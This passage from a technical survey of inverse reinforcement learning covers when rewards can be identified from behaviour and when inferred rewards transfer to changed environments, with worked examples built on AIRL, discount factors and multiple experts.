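In the two-state environment with $\lambda = 1$, an agent with $R(2) - R(1) = 0.01$ moves to state 2 with probability 0.502, and an agent with a difference of $-0.01$ does so with probability 0.498. The two policies are almost the same, but the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. A slight habit that has nothing to do with either state could turn one policy into the other. The same problem arises in any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, because shrinking any two rewards towards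 zero makes the resulting policies more and more alike without changing how either reward ranks policies. This worst case concerns nearly indifferent agents, and an agent with strong preferences leaves more room for error, provided that the rest of the model is right.

More data cannot correct a wrong model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees also cover an expert who isn't optimal for any reward in the observer's class, but the estimate then approaches the weights whose predicted behaviour is closest to the expert's. If the watchman who switches with probability 0.731 starts equally often at either gate, he spends half his time at each, so the best-fitting state reward is constant and predicts that he will switch half the time. A longer record makes the observer more certain of this answer. The guarantee still holds, since this is the closest available prediction, but the reward has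 nothing to do with the watchman's motive.

### Inferring rewards and irrationality together

Without further assumptions, an observer can't infer both a person's reward and how they choose from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. Perfect optimisation is one planner and entropy-regularised choice is another. Other planners could represent procrastination, habit or a tendency to overlook certain options.

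The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So if every planner is possible, the observer cannot rule out any reward.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward. For the watchman who always switches, three of the simplest explanations are these:

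| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for switching, 0 for staying |
| take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for switching, 0 for staying |
| always switch, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The same construction works for any policy. A program that specifies the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three pairs. No pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward reproduces it. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation an observer wants, which separates a person's real aims from their mistakes, contains information that the policy alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it likely to be more complex, though this argument is less rigorous than the result about the three pairs.

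Excluding such degenerate explanations by hand would still leave a symmetry. Given any planner and reward that explain a person's behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone who usually gets what they want from someone who reliably achieves the opposite. Watching the person in other environments doesn't help either, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour in all of them.

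The entropy-regularised model avoids this problem by assuming that the agent takes better actions more often. Most people would accept this assumption for most human choices, but the formulas for recovering rewards also require knowing exactly how the frequency of an action depends on the loss from taking it. An observer could try to learn this relation from tasks where the reward is known, such as games that people are trying to win, and then apply it elsewhere. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, but someone who plays chess carefully may not drive that way.

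## Which inferred rewards still work when the environment changes?

Suppose the true reward in the two-state environment is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent switches in state 1 and stays in state 2. An observer explains this with the indicator reward, which is 1 for those two choices and 0 otherwise. Then someone rewires the controls so that "switch" keeps the agent in its current state and "stay" moves it to the other.

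A machine that optimises the indicator reward takes the same actions as before, so the observer would have done just as well to copy the agent's actions. In state 2 it takes "stay", which now moves it to state 1, and in state 1 it takes "switch", which now keeps it there. It collects the full indicator reward at every step, but under the true reward it earns 0 from state 1, where it could have earned 9.

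Any state reward with $R(2) > R(1)$ would have transferred. Such a reward doesn't depend on the actions, so a machine that optimises it finds whichever action now leads to state 2.

However, a state reward can fit the observed policy and still fail when the environment changes. In the four-state environment, the rewards (0.9, −1, 1, 0) and (−0.9, −1, 1, 0) fit the policy equally well. Suppose the agent must now choose to stay permanently in either state 1 or state 4. It should choose state 1 under the first reward and state 4 under the second.

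### An agent that values the action itself

The night watchman example shows the opposite failure. Suppose his only reward is 1 each time he takes the action "switch". Among rewards on states alone, only constant ones make "always switch" optimal. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a machine that optimises one may switch always, sometimes or never. Its total under the watchman's own reward can therefore be anything from 0 to 10.

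The observer at least has a warning here, because no state reward singles out the watchman's policy, but with some agents there is no warning. Suppose an entropy-regularised agent receives a reward of 9.66 for switching in state 1, −10.24 for switching in state 2, and a slightly negative reward for staying in either. It behaves exactly like an agent with the state reward (0, 1), so an observer who assumes a state reward will infer (0, 1). After the rewiring, "switch" in state 1 leaves the agent where it is, so it can collect 9.66 repeatedly. It almost never leaves state 1, whereas an observer using the inferred reward would predict that it spends most of its time in state 2.

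### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method specifically for transfer. They assume an entropy-regularised expert. The method, AIRL for short, trains a policy together with a classifier, the discriminator, in repeated rounds:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
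2. Train the discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward, and improve the policy so that its steps become harder to tell from the expert's.

The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is the function to be learned. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the policy maximises $f$ plus a bonus for randomness. Training ends, ideally, when the policy matches the expert's and the discriminator can do no better than one half everywhere. Then $e^f = \pi(a \mid s)$, and $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

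This is the short-sighted reward. In the two-state example with an entropy weight of 1, it is −0.34 for switching in state 1 and −1.24 for staying there. After the rewiring, a machine that optimises it remains in state 1, as it did with the indicator reward.

Fu and colleagues therefore give $f$ a particular form:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $g$ is the reward they want to keep, and $h$ is a potential that can absorb the shaping. For the two-state example, matching $f$ to the expert's behaviour gives four equations:

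$$g(1) + 0.9\,h(2) - h(1) = -0.34, \qquad g(1) + 0.9\,h(1) - h(1) = -1.24,$$
$$g(2) + 0.9\,h(2) - h(2) = -0.34, \qquad g(2) + 0.9\,h(1) - h(2) = -1.24.$$

The difference between the first two gives $h(2) - h(1) = 1$, and the difference between the first and the third then gives $g(2) - g(1) = 1$. So $g$ is the true reward and $h$ is the value function, each up to a constant. Fu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and training reaches the optimum.

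The split recovers the reward only because $g$ depends on the state alone. If $g$ could also depend on the action, then $h = 0$ and $g = \log \pi$ would solve the equations equally well.

### Must a robust reward depend on states alone?

Fu and colleagues call an inferred reward disentangled for a given set of environments if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward in each of them. They assume that the true reward depends only on the state, and argue that a reward disentangled for all environments must then also depend only on the state.

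The proof uses an environment with three states, S, A and B. From S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and from A and B the agent can only return to S. The true reward is 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B, so the agent should always choose $a$. Without discounting, a state-action reward of 1 for $a$, −1 for $b$ and 0 for returning explains this behavior equally well. If the environment changes so that $a$ leads to B and $b$ leads to A, an agent with the state-action reward still chooses $a$ and receives a true reward of −1 on each round trip.

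The example shows that a state-action reward can fail, but the theorem also covers rewards on triples, $R(s,a,s')$, and is too strong for them. Potential shaping of the form $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ depends on the next state, yet it preserves the optimal policy in every environment with the same discount factor. The rewards −0.34 and −1.24 illustrate the difference. The reward of −0.34 fails after the rewiring if it is given for taking "switch" in state 1. If it is given for arriving in state 2 instead, a machine that optimises it takes "stay" in state 1 and reaches the right state.

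The observer can't tell from the training environment which of these rewards on triples to choose. Before the rewiring, "switch" in state 1 never leads back to state 1, so the observer can assign any reward to that transition. After the rewiring, the transition happens every time the agent chooses "switch" in state 1. Restricting the reward to states removes the freedom to choose that reward arbitrarily.

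The theorem also doesn't justify using state rewards when the true reward depends on actions. The true reward is then disentangled for every environment, but it isn't a state reward.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a reward on states alone, but recovered a shaped version when it learned a reward on states and actions.

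They then ran two transfer tests in simulated physics. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and the wall it has to go around shifts between training and testing, so that the old route is blocked. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and then the experimenters shrink and disable two of its front legs. In each case they learned a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy with it in the changed one. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

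| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | no reward recovered | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, and GAIL learns only a policy. In the maze, the state reward did almost as well as the true one. With the state-action reward, the point followed the old route into the wall, and the result was slightly worse than reusing an old policy. With the state reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, but it scored less than half of what the true reward made possible. The other methods didn't get the ant to move forward at all.

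GAN-GCL did badly with either kind of reward, and Fu and colleagues found that it learned poorly even in the original tasks. Restricting the reward to states doesn't help if the method can't fit the behaviour.

Even when the environment stayed the same, AIRL scored lower with a state reward than with a state-action reward on each of four standard tasks. The difference was small on three, but on the "half-cheetah", a two-legged runner, the score fell from 1,839.8 to 891.9. Fu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a true reward that penalizes effort would produce one.

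### Linked states

"Suitably connected" means that all states are linked to one another. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them.

If two state rewards give an entropy-regularised agent the same policy, they can differ only by shaping with a potential whose expected value at the next state does not depend on the action. Fu and colleagues conclude that all the possible next states have the same potential, and the links between states then extend this equality to the whole environment.

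The conclusion follows when transitions are deterministic, but it may not when they are noisy. For example, suppose a driver can be in the left lane, in the right lane or broken down. From any state, one action leads to the left lane with probability 0.7 and to the right lane with probability 0.2, and the other action swaps these probabilities. Both actions lead to a breakdown with probability 0.1. All states are linked, since each can lead to all three, but the driver's choices don't affect the chance of a breakdown. The observer can therefore add any amount to the reward for being broken down without changing the predicted behaviour. If a slower road without breakdowns opens, the observer can't tell from the inferred reward whether the driver will take it.

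Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues don't state precisely what role the choice of actions plays, and that the condition is insufficient on some readings. Cao and colleagues' counterexample is an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All states are linked, but the policy gives no information about the reward because there is only one action to choose.

In their corrected definition, two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, by the same action or by different ones. Corollary 4 also requires that either transitions are deterministic or every state has as many actions with linearly independent successor distributions as it has possible next states. (Distributions are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others.) Under this condition, a state reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states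 are linked. The driver has two actions and three possible next states, so the corollary doesn't apply.

Grid worlds and other neatly structured environments can fail the linking condition. The environment with S, A and B fails it because the agent alternates between S and the other two states, so no state leads to both S and A. Cao and colleagues show that in such a case the observer can add $c$ to the rewards in one group of states and subtract $c/\gamma$ from those in the other without changing any decision. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1.8$, the true reward (0, 1, −1) becomes (1.8, −1, −3). Under either reward, the agent moves back and forth between S and A, with a value of 4.74 starting from S. Suppose the environment changes so that the agent can also stay in S. Staying there forever has a value of 0 under the true reward, so the agent keeps alternating, but a value of 18 under the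 altered reward, so it never leaves. Both rewards depend only on the state, so restricting rewards to states was not enough here to ensure that the inferred reward would still work after the change.

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues suggest letting the agent stay put in every state during the demonstrations, provided it can reach any state from any other. Each state is then linked to all its successors.

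Irregular environments meet the condition in Corollary 3 more easily. With $n$ states, the corollary requires only that the differences between successor distributions span $n-1$ dimensions. The random environments with 16 states and 4 actions have 48 such differences, which span all 15 required dimensions with probability one if the transition probabilities are drawn at random. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also analyzes transferability in terms of rank, the number of independent rows in a table of transitions, in the limit where the discount factor approaches 1.

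### Later methods

AIRL needs a second network for the shaping term. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by matching only how often the expert is in each state. It trains an entropy-regularised policy on the current reward, compares the policy's distribution over states with the expert's, and then raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more often than the policy does. Because the method doesn't use the expert's actions, a user can also specify the desired distribution by hand, for example as a cluster around a goal.

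Ni and colleagues stress that their method produces a stationary reward, which can train a new policy from scratch. They report that this reward transfers behaviour across changes in dynamics and speeds up learning in tasks that are hard to explore. On the standard tasks, they found that AIRL performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning". They used their own version of AIRL with a different learning algorithm, so this finding doesn't refute the earlier transfer results, but it suggests that those results are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

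Ni and colleagues rely on the theorem of Fu and colleagues for their claim that the recovered reward works under any dynamics, so the claim needs the same correction for noise. Ignoring the actions can also keep the observer from noticing that a state reward is the wrong kind, because the watchman who switches with probability 0.731 can have the same state distribution as one who acts at random.

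*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps the action in the reward and still aims for transfer. It learns a reward $r(s,a)$ together with a potential based on empowerment, a measure of how much influence the agent has over its next state. Tying the potential to empowerment determines which of the many shaped rewards the method returns, but the choice is right only if empowerment happens to track the agent's values. In the two-state environment, the agent has equal influence in both states, so the potential is constant and removes no shaping from the reward. The method therefore returns $\log \pi$ again, which fails after the rewiring.

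### Small changes in the transitions

Skalse shows that a reward on triples inferred in one environment is not guaranteed to work after even a slight change to that environment. If the old and new transition probabilities differ at all, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour differ from each other in the new environment by the largest amount his measure allows. This holds for perfect optimisers, Boltzmann-rational agents and entropy-regularised agents.

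Large rewards that cancel on average can stop cancelling when transition probabilities change. For example, an action might lead to two equally likely next states, with a reward of 10,000 for one and −10,000 for the other. If the probabilities shift to 0.51 and 0.49, the action earns an extra 200 on average.

The example depends on enormous rewards. If the observer can limit their size, a small change in the environment has a limited effect on which choices look best. Suppose a state-action reward differs from the true one by potential shaping, with potentials that span at most 10. If one per cent of the probability moves from one next state to another, the shaping fails to cancel by at most $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 10 = 0.09$ per step, or 0.9 over the whole future. The learned reward still leads to the right choice when the options differ in value by more than 0.9. *Towards the Transferability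 of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to local changes in the transitions. It also shows that transfer to arbitrary transitions requires at least two experts in sufficiently different environments.

### A different discount factor

The observer may also want to use the reward for a machine that discounts future rewards less than the demonstrator does. Shaping then no longer cancels, just as when the observer gets the discount factor wrong. If the demonstrator's factor is $\gamma_1$ and the machine's is $\gamma_2$, shaping leaves an extra reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ for every arrival in $s'$.

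To see it at work, shape the state reward (0, 1) with $\gamma_1 = 0.9$, a potential of −20 in state 1 and a potential of 0 in state 2:

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 20 |
| State 2 | 1 | −17 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 switches in state 1 and stays in state 2, as it would under the true reward. Switching lowers its reward from 2 to 1 per step, but the one-time reward of 20 outweighs that loss. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stays in state 1, which is worth 200, and accepts a penalty of 17 to return there from state 2. It therefore leaves the state that is good under the true reward for the one that is worthless.

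Skalse proves that a method whose data don't determine the potential can't guarantee that its inferred reward will transfer to a different discount factor. The only exception is when all actions in each state have the same successor distribution, so choices don't matter. Even a tiny difference in the discount factor allows the largest possible error, as with a difference in the transitions. For a machine with a discount factor of 0.91, a potential of −200 in state 1 would reverse the behaviour described above.

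If the observer knows a state reward up to a constant, no choice of potential remains, and the reward works with every discount factor. With AIRL, the observer can therefore reuse $g$ when the transitions, the discount factor, or both change. The function $f$ of current and next state still works under new transitions, but not with a new discount factor.

A state reward inferred from a perfect optimiser is less reliable. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take a reward of $x$ on the next step or a reward of 1 on the step after, and it chooses to wait. The observer learns only that $x$ is less than 0.9. That isn't enough to decide whether a machine with a discount factor of 0.3 should wait, because waiting is right if $x = 0.1$ and wrong if $x = 0.5$.

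### Averaging over the rewards that fit

When no further data are available, the observer still has to choose a policy for the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing approaches by how they handle the ambiguity. Some use any reward that fits the data, without knowing whether it is the right one. Others minimise the worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising the average loss instead.

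To minimize the average loss over rewards, the observer only has to compute the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid, and plan with it. A policy's loss under a reward is the best possible return minus the policy's return. Averaged over rewards, the best possible return doesn't depend on the policy, and the policy's return equals its return under the average reward, because returns are linear in rewards. The same argument works if the new environment comes with a cost limit. Lazzati and Metelli also give closed formulas for the centroid and a way to estimate it from recorded demonstrations.

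The average depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli want weights that favour no policy before the data arrive. For state-action rewards, one way is to draw the values $V(s)$ from a distribution symmetric about zero, and the losses of all rejected actions from one distribution with mean $c$. The values then average to zero in the formula for the feasible set, so the average reward is 0 for the expert's actions and $-c$ for all others. Apart from scale and zero point, this is the indicator reward again. With these weights, the best policy on average repeats the expert's actions wherever they now lead, including in the rewired environment. If there is a cost limit, the machine repeats them as often as the limit allows.

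If we instead average over state rewards, giving equal weight to all those between −1 and 1 that fit the policy, we get $(-1/3,\ 1/3)$ in the two-state environment. After the rewiring, a machine that plans with this average heads for state 2 and earns 9 starting from state 1, compared with 0 when it plans with the averaged state-action reward. Both averages use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from averaging over state rewards rather than state-action rewards.

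In the four-state environment, the average state reward is (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0). It preserves the order of states 1, 2 and 3, which is all that could be inferred from the behaviour. But it rates states 1 and 4 equally, so a machine that must settle in one of them may choose either. If the true reward is 0.9 or −0.9 in state 1 and 0 in state 4, the wrong choice loses 9 in total reward. Averaging minimises the average loss over all the candidate rewards, but the loss under the agent's actual reward can still be large.

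### What each kind of reward assumes about the agent

To choose a domain is to predict what the agent will keep caring about when the environment changes. Before the rewiring, several rewards explain a watchman who always switches, and they part ways afterwards:

| Reward | What the watchman does after the rewiring |
|---|---|
| 1 for taking the action "switch" | takes "switch" and stands still |
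| 1 for moving from one gate to the other | takes "stay" and keeps walking |
| the same in both states | has no preference |

Under a state-action reward, he likes the action whatever it brings about. Under a reward on moves, he likes to walk, and under a state reward, he cares only about his position. The first two fit his behaviour in the original environment equally well, so even an observer who rightly rejects state rewards can't predict what he will do here.

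How plausible each assumption is depends on what the model counts as an action. The ant's actions are torques at its joints, and a runner probably doesn't value particular torques for their own sake. The case for a state reward is therefore strong for that kind of agent, apart from a penalty for effort. A household, however, pays for a car when it buys one, and a reward on states alone would leave out the price unless the state also recorded that the household had just made a purchase.

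## What further observations or assumptions pin the reward down?

To tell whether the night watchman likes the action "switch" or likes to walk, an observer can rewire the controls and watch him again. If that isn't possible, the observer has to add an assumption, and economists have a standard one.

### Environments chosen by the observer

Amin and Singh asked how much an observer could learn by designing the environments. The agent perfectly optimises a reward on states, and the observer sees its whole policy in each environment. Two actions are enough if the observer can set the transition probabilities at will.

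The experiments begin with a search for the best and the worst state. The observer pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. Each pair is a copy of the two-state environment, so the agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates.

The observer then places every other state on the scale between these two. In state $s$, the agent can either stay for good or enter a lottery. The lottery sends it to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise, and it remains there forever. The agent prefers the lottery exactly when

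$$\alpha R_{\min} + (1-\alpha) R_{\max} > R(s).$$

The observer offers a worse lottery next time if the agent accepts and a better one if it refuses. Each experiment halves the range in which $R(s)$ can lie, and the observer can search for all states' rewards in parallel. With 1,000 states, the observer needs ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to locate the others to within 1 per cent of the range. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

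The four-state environment could not distinguish the rewards (0.9, −1, 1, 0) and (−0.9, −1, 1, 0), but adding one lottery can. Under both rewards, state 3 is the best and state 2 is the worst, and a fair lottery between them is worth 0 per step. An agent in state 1 refuses this lottery under the first reward and accepts it under the second.

The reward's scale and zero point remain undetermined, because a perfect optimiser's behaviour never depends on them. Cao and colleagues report that the same limit applies to a later paper by Amin, Jiang and Singh, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

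The method fails if the reward depends on actions. Suppose the agent only wants to take the second action, which moves it to the partner state in the pair tests and keeps it in place in the lottery tests. It always moves in the pair tests, so all states look equally good. It then refuses every lottery, so every state tested looks as good as the best. Repeating an experiment with the two actions swapped would expose the problem. The method is also sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong choice sends the search into the wrong half of the range and later choices can't correct it. If an agent chose wrongly in one test out of 20, about 30 per cent of the seven-step searches would contain at least one wrong choice.

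Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only choose from a given list of environments, such as mazes with different walls. If an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and that path passes through square y, the observer can't tell whether y is also rewarding. In a maze with different walls, y may no longer be on the way to x. In their example, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no reward on other squares, the reward at y must then be at least $0.8^7$ times the reward at x, or about 21 per cent of it.

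At each step, their algorithm greedily chooses the maze that is sure to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. A maze never eliminates more candidates later than it would have earlier, and these diminishing returns give the greedy rule a guarantee. If the best strategy with $m$ experiments is sure to eliminate a certain volume, the greedy rule eliminates all but $\varepsilon$ of that volume with at most $m \ln(V/\varepsilon)$ experiments, where $V$ is an upper bound on the initial volume.

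Tests of the approach used 10 by 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Ng and Russell's program did badly with a single maze. Even the best combination of 100 random mazes and ten penalties left an average error of more than 5 in the square whose reward it estimated least accurately.

### Two discount factors

An entropy-regularised agent already reveals its losses, so the observer lacks only the value of each state. By Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues, a second policy can supply the values, if it comes from the same reward under a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. Both policies must give the same reward:

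$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s') = \lambda \log \tilde\pi(a \mid s) + \tilde V(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a) \tilde V(s').$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, these are $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. To check whether they have more than one solution, we can subtract one solution from another, which removes the logarithms and leaves equations for the differences $w$ in $V$ and $\tilde w$ in $\tilde V$. The theorem requires that at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant in every solution of these equations. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant, provided some reward fits both policies.

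In the two-state environment with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, let $D = w(2) - w(1)$ and $\tilde D = \tilde w(2) - \tilde w(1)$. Comparing the equations for staying in the two states gives $0.1 D = 0.5 \tilde D$. Comparing switching with staying in state 1 gives $0.9 D = 0.5 \tilde D$. Both equations hold only if $D = \tilde D = 0$, so the observer can find the values up to a constant.

The watchman who switches with probability 0.731 shows what the second discount factor adds. His true reward is 1 for switching and 0 for staying, and the entropy weight is 1. Shaping that reward with values of 0 and 1 for the two states gives another that fits equally well at 0.9:

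| Reward | $R(1,\text{stay})$ | $R(1,\text{switch})$ | $R(2,\text{stay})$ | $R(2,\text{switch})$ | Chance of switching at 0.9 | Chance of switching at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 from both states | 0.731 from both states |
| shaped | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.731 from both states | 0.66 from state 1, 0.79 from state 2 |

A less patient watchman with the same reward still switches with probability 0.731, which rules out the shaped reward.

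The equations also give the observer one check. The log-odds of switching in the two states must have the same sum at both discount factors, because the values cancel. The sums would differ if, for example, the second watchman acted more randomly than the first. However, the check doesn't catch a wrong discount factor. If an agent with the state reward (0, 1) is observed at 0.9 and 0.5, but the observer believes the second factor is 0.6, the check still passes. The observer then puts the difference in value between the states at 1.33 instead of 1, and infers a nonexistent penalty of 0.3 for moving to state 2.

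Cao and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a program the exact policy and transition probabilities, and it searched for a reward by numerical optimisation from six random starting points. When it had only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, it reproduced that policy almost perfectly but returned the wrong reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, with errors about ten times smaller. They also prove that two discount factors are always enough for steering problems with a quadratic reward, such as keeping a car in its lane.

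Estimated policies are less forgiving. As Cao and colleagues note, everything depends on how well conditioned the equations are, that is, on how little they magnify errors in the data. We calculated the typical error in $V(2) - V(1)$ for the watchman, with a record of 1,000 moves at a discount factor of 0.9 and another 1,000 at a second factor:

| Second discount factor | Typical error in $V(2) - V(1)$ |
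|---|---|
| 0.89 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 |

In theory, any difference between the discount factors is enough to pin down the reward. But with a discount factor of 0.89, the observer needs about 2,100 times as much data as with one of 0.5 to reach the same accuracy.

For a perfect optimiser, a second discount factor only adds inequalities. Suppose the agent gave up a reward of $x$ for a reward of 1 one step later at a discount factor of 0.9. If it still waits at a discount factor of 0.3, the upper limit on $x$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The observer would need many discount factors to narrow $x$ to a small range.

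### New transition probabilities and the domain of the reward

Rewiring the controls also meets the condition of Theorem 2, so it identifies the reward of a watchman who likes the action "switch". But the theorem assumes that $R(s,a)$ stays the same when the transitions change, and this is false for a watchman who likes to walk. This second watchman takes "switch" with probability 0.731 before the rewiring and "stay" with the same probability afterwards. His log-odds of "switch" add up to 2 before and −2 after, so the check fails and no state-action reward fits both records.

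The observer could allow rewards on triples, $R(s,a,s')$. Many of these fit both records, because no combination of state, action and next state occurs in both environments. The records therefore share no reward values, and each is as ambiguous as it was alone. Changing the discount factor avoids this difficulty, because the transitions stay the same and $R(s,a)$ is as expressive as a reward on triples.

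### A test for any number of experts

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation. Let $P_a^1$ and $P_a^2$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

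The table has $2n$ columns, one for each unknown value. Its rank is at most $2n-1$, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. With three experts, the limit is $3n-1$.

Rolland and colleagues found that the rank condition held in all 100 of their random trials with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a grid of 100 squares, both for two experts who faced different amounts of noise and for two who differed only in their discount factors.

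When only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The differences between the actions' successor distributions must span $n-1$ dimensions, which is also the condition for identifying a state reward from a single entropy-regularised agent. This holds whenever the agent can stay put in every state and can get from any state to any other, so two discount factors suffice in such environments. To see why, suppose a function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. Staying put leaves the function unchanged, so that expected value must equal its current value. In a state where the function is highest, all possible next states must then have the same value, and because the agent can reach every state from there, the function is constant.

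Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the test give the wrong answer, since almost any error raises the rank of a table. Rolland and colleagues therefore compute the table's second smallest singular value, which measures how far the table is from losing another rank. If each estimated transition table is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in spectral norm, the condition is guaranteed to hold when this value exceeds $\varepsilon \sqrt{2k}\, \max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. For the two-state environment with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, we get a value of 0.33, which allows an $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.18. With 0.9 and 0.89, the limit falls to 0.004. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so confirming the condition for the second pair takes about 1,900 times as many samples as for the first.

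The results of Rolland and colleagues also hold if the agent's bonus for randomness takes a strongly convex form other than entropy, as long as the observer knows which. The experts must still share one reward, but two people with different discount factors may well want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent adapt as its environment changes over time.

### What lies beyond the agent's control

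Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if part of the state is exogenous, meaning that neither the agent nor the rest of the state can influence how it changes. The weather is an example. If the reward is raised by 5 on every rainy day, the agent collects the extra reward whatever it does, so it behaves the same way in every climate. Many economic models include customer demand or market prices as exogenous variables, so their rewards cannot be fully identified.

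Some predictions don't require the missing information. A reward that assigns the wrong value to rain still predicts behaviour correctly as long as the agent can neither affect nor avoid the rain. More generally, Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed experts yields an optimal policy in a new environment exactly when observing another expert there would add no information about the reward.

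One test of this used a grid with a wind that pushes the agent, whose 400 states each combined a position with a wind direction. After four experts with different wind distributions, further experts did not narrow down the reward. The reward remained ambiguous, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind distribution. A second test used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but two experts were enough to predict a firm's behaviour under much larger productivity shocks.

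Knowing the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. In the firm's case, the reward is a weighted sum of output, capital left after depreciation, and investment, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. An observer who knows these are the three features has only the weights to find, and can identify the reward exactly, including its zero point. This works because no combination of the three features is constant or depends on productivity alone, so the known form excludes the ambiguous rewards. An observer who left out a feature that mattered to the firm could not be sure of identifying the reward.

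### A known end

A deadline changes an agent's behaviour much as a different discount factor does. The agent considers only the immediate reward at its last decision, but also considers later rewards when making earlier decisions. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) showed that this difference can identify a reward from behaviour in a single environment, if the reward function does not change over time.

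They consider an entropy-regularised agent with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability then equals its total reward, apart from a constant. The observer therefore knows the totals and has to work out the individual rewards. In the two-state environment, suppose the agent starts in state 1 and makes two decisions, without discounting. The four possible trajectories have the totals

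$$2R(1,\text{stay}), \quad R(1,\text{stay}) + R(1,\text{switch}), \quad R(1,\text{switch}) + R(2,\text{stay}), \quad R(1,\text{switch}) + R(2,\text{switch}).$$

Each total contains one reward that the earlier ones do not, so the observer can solve for them in turn.

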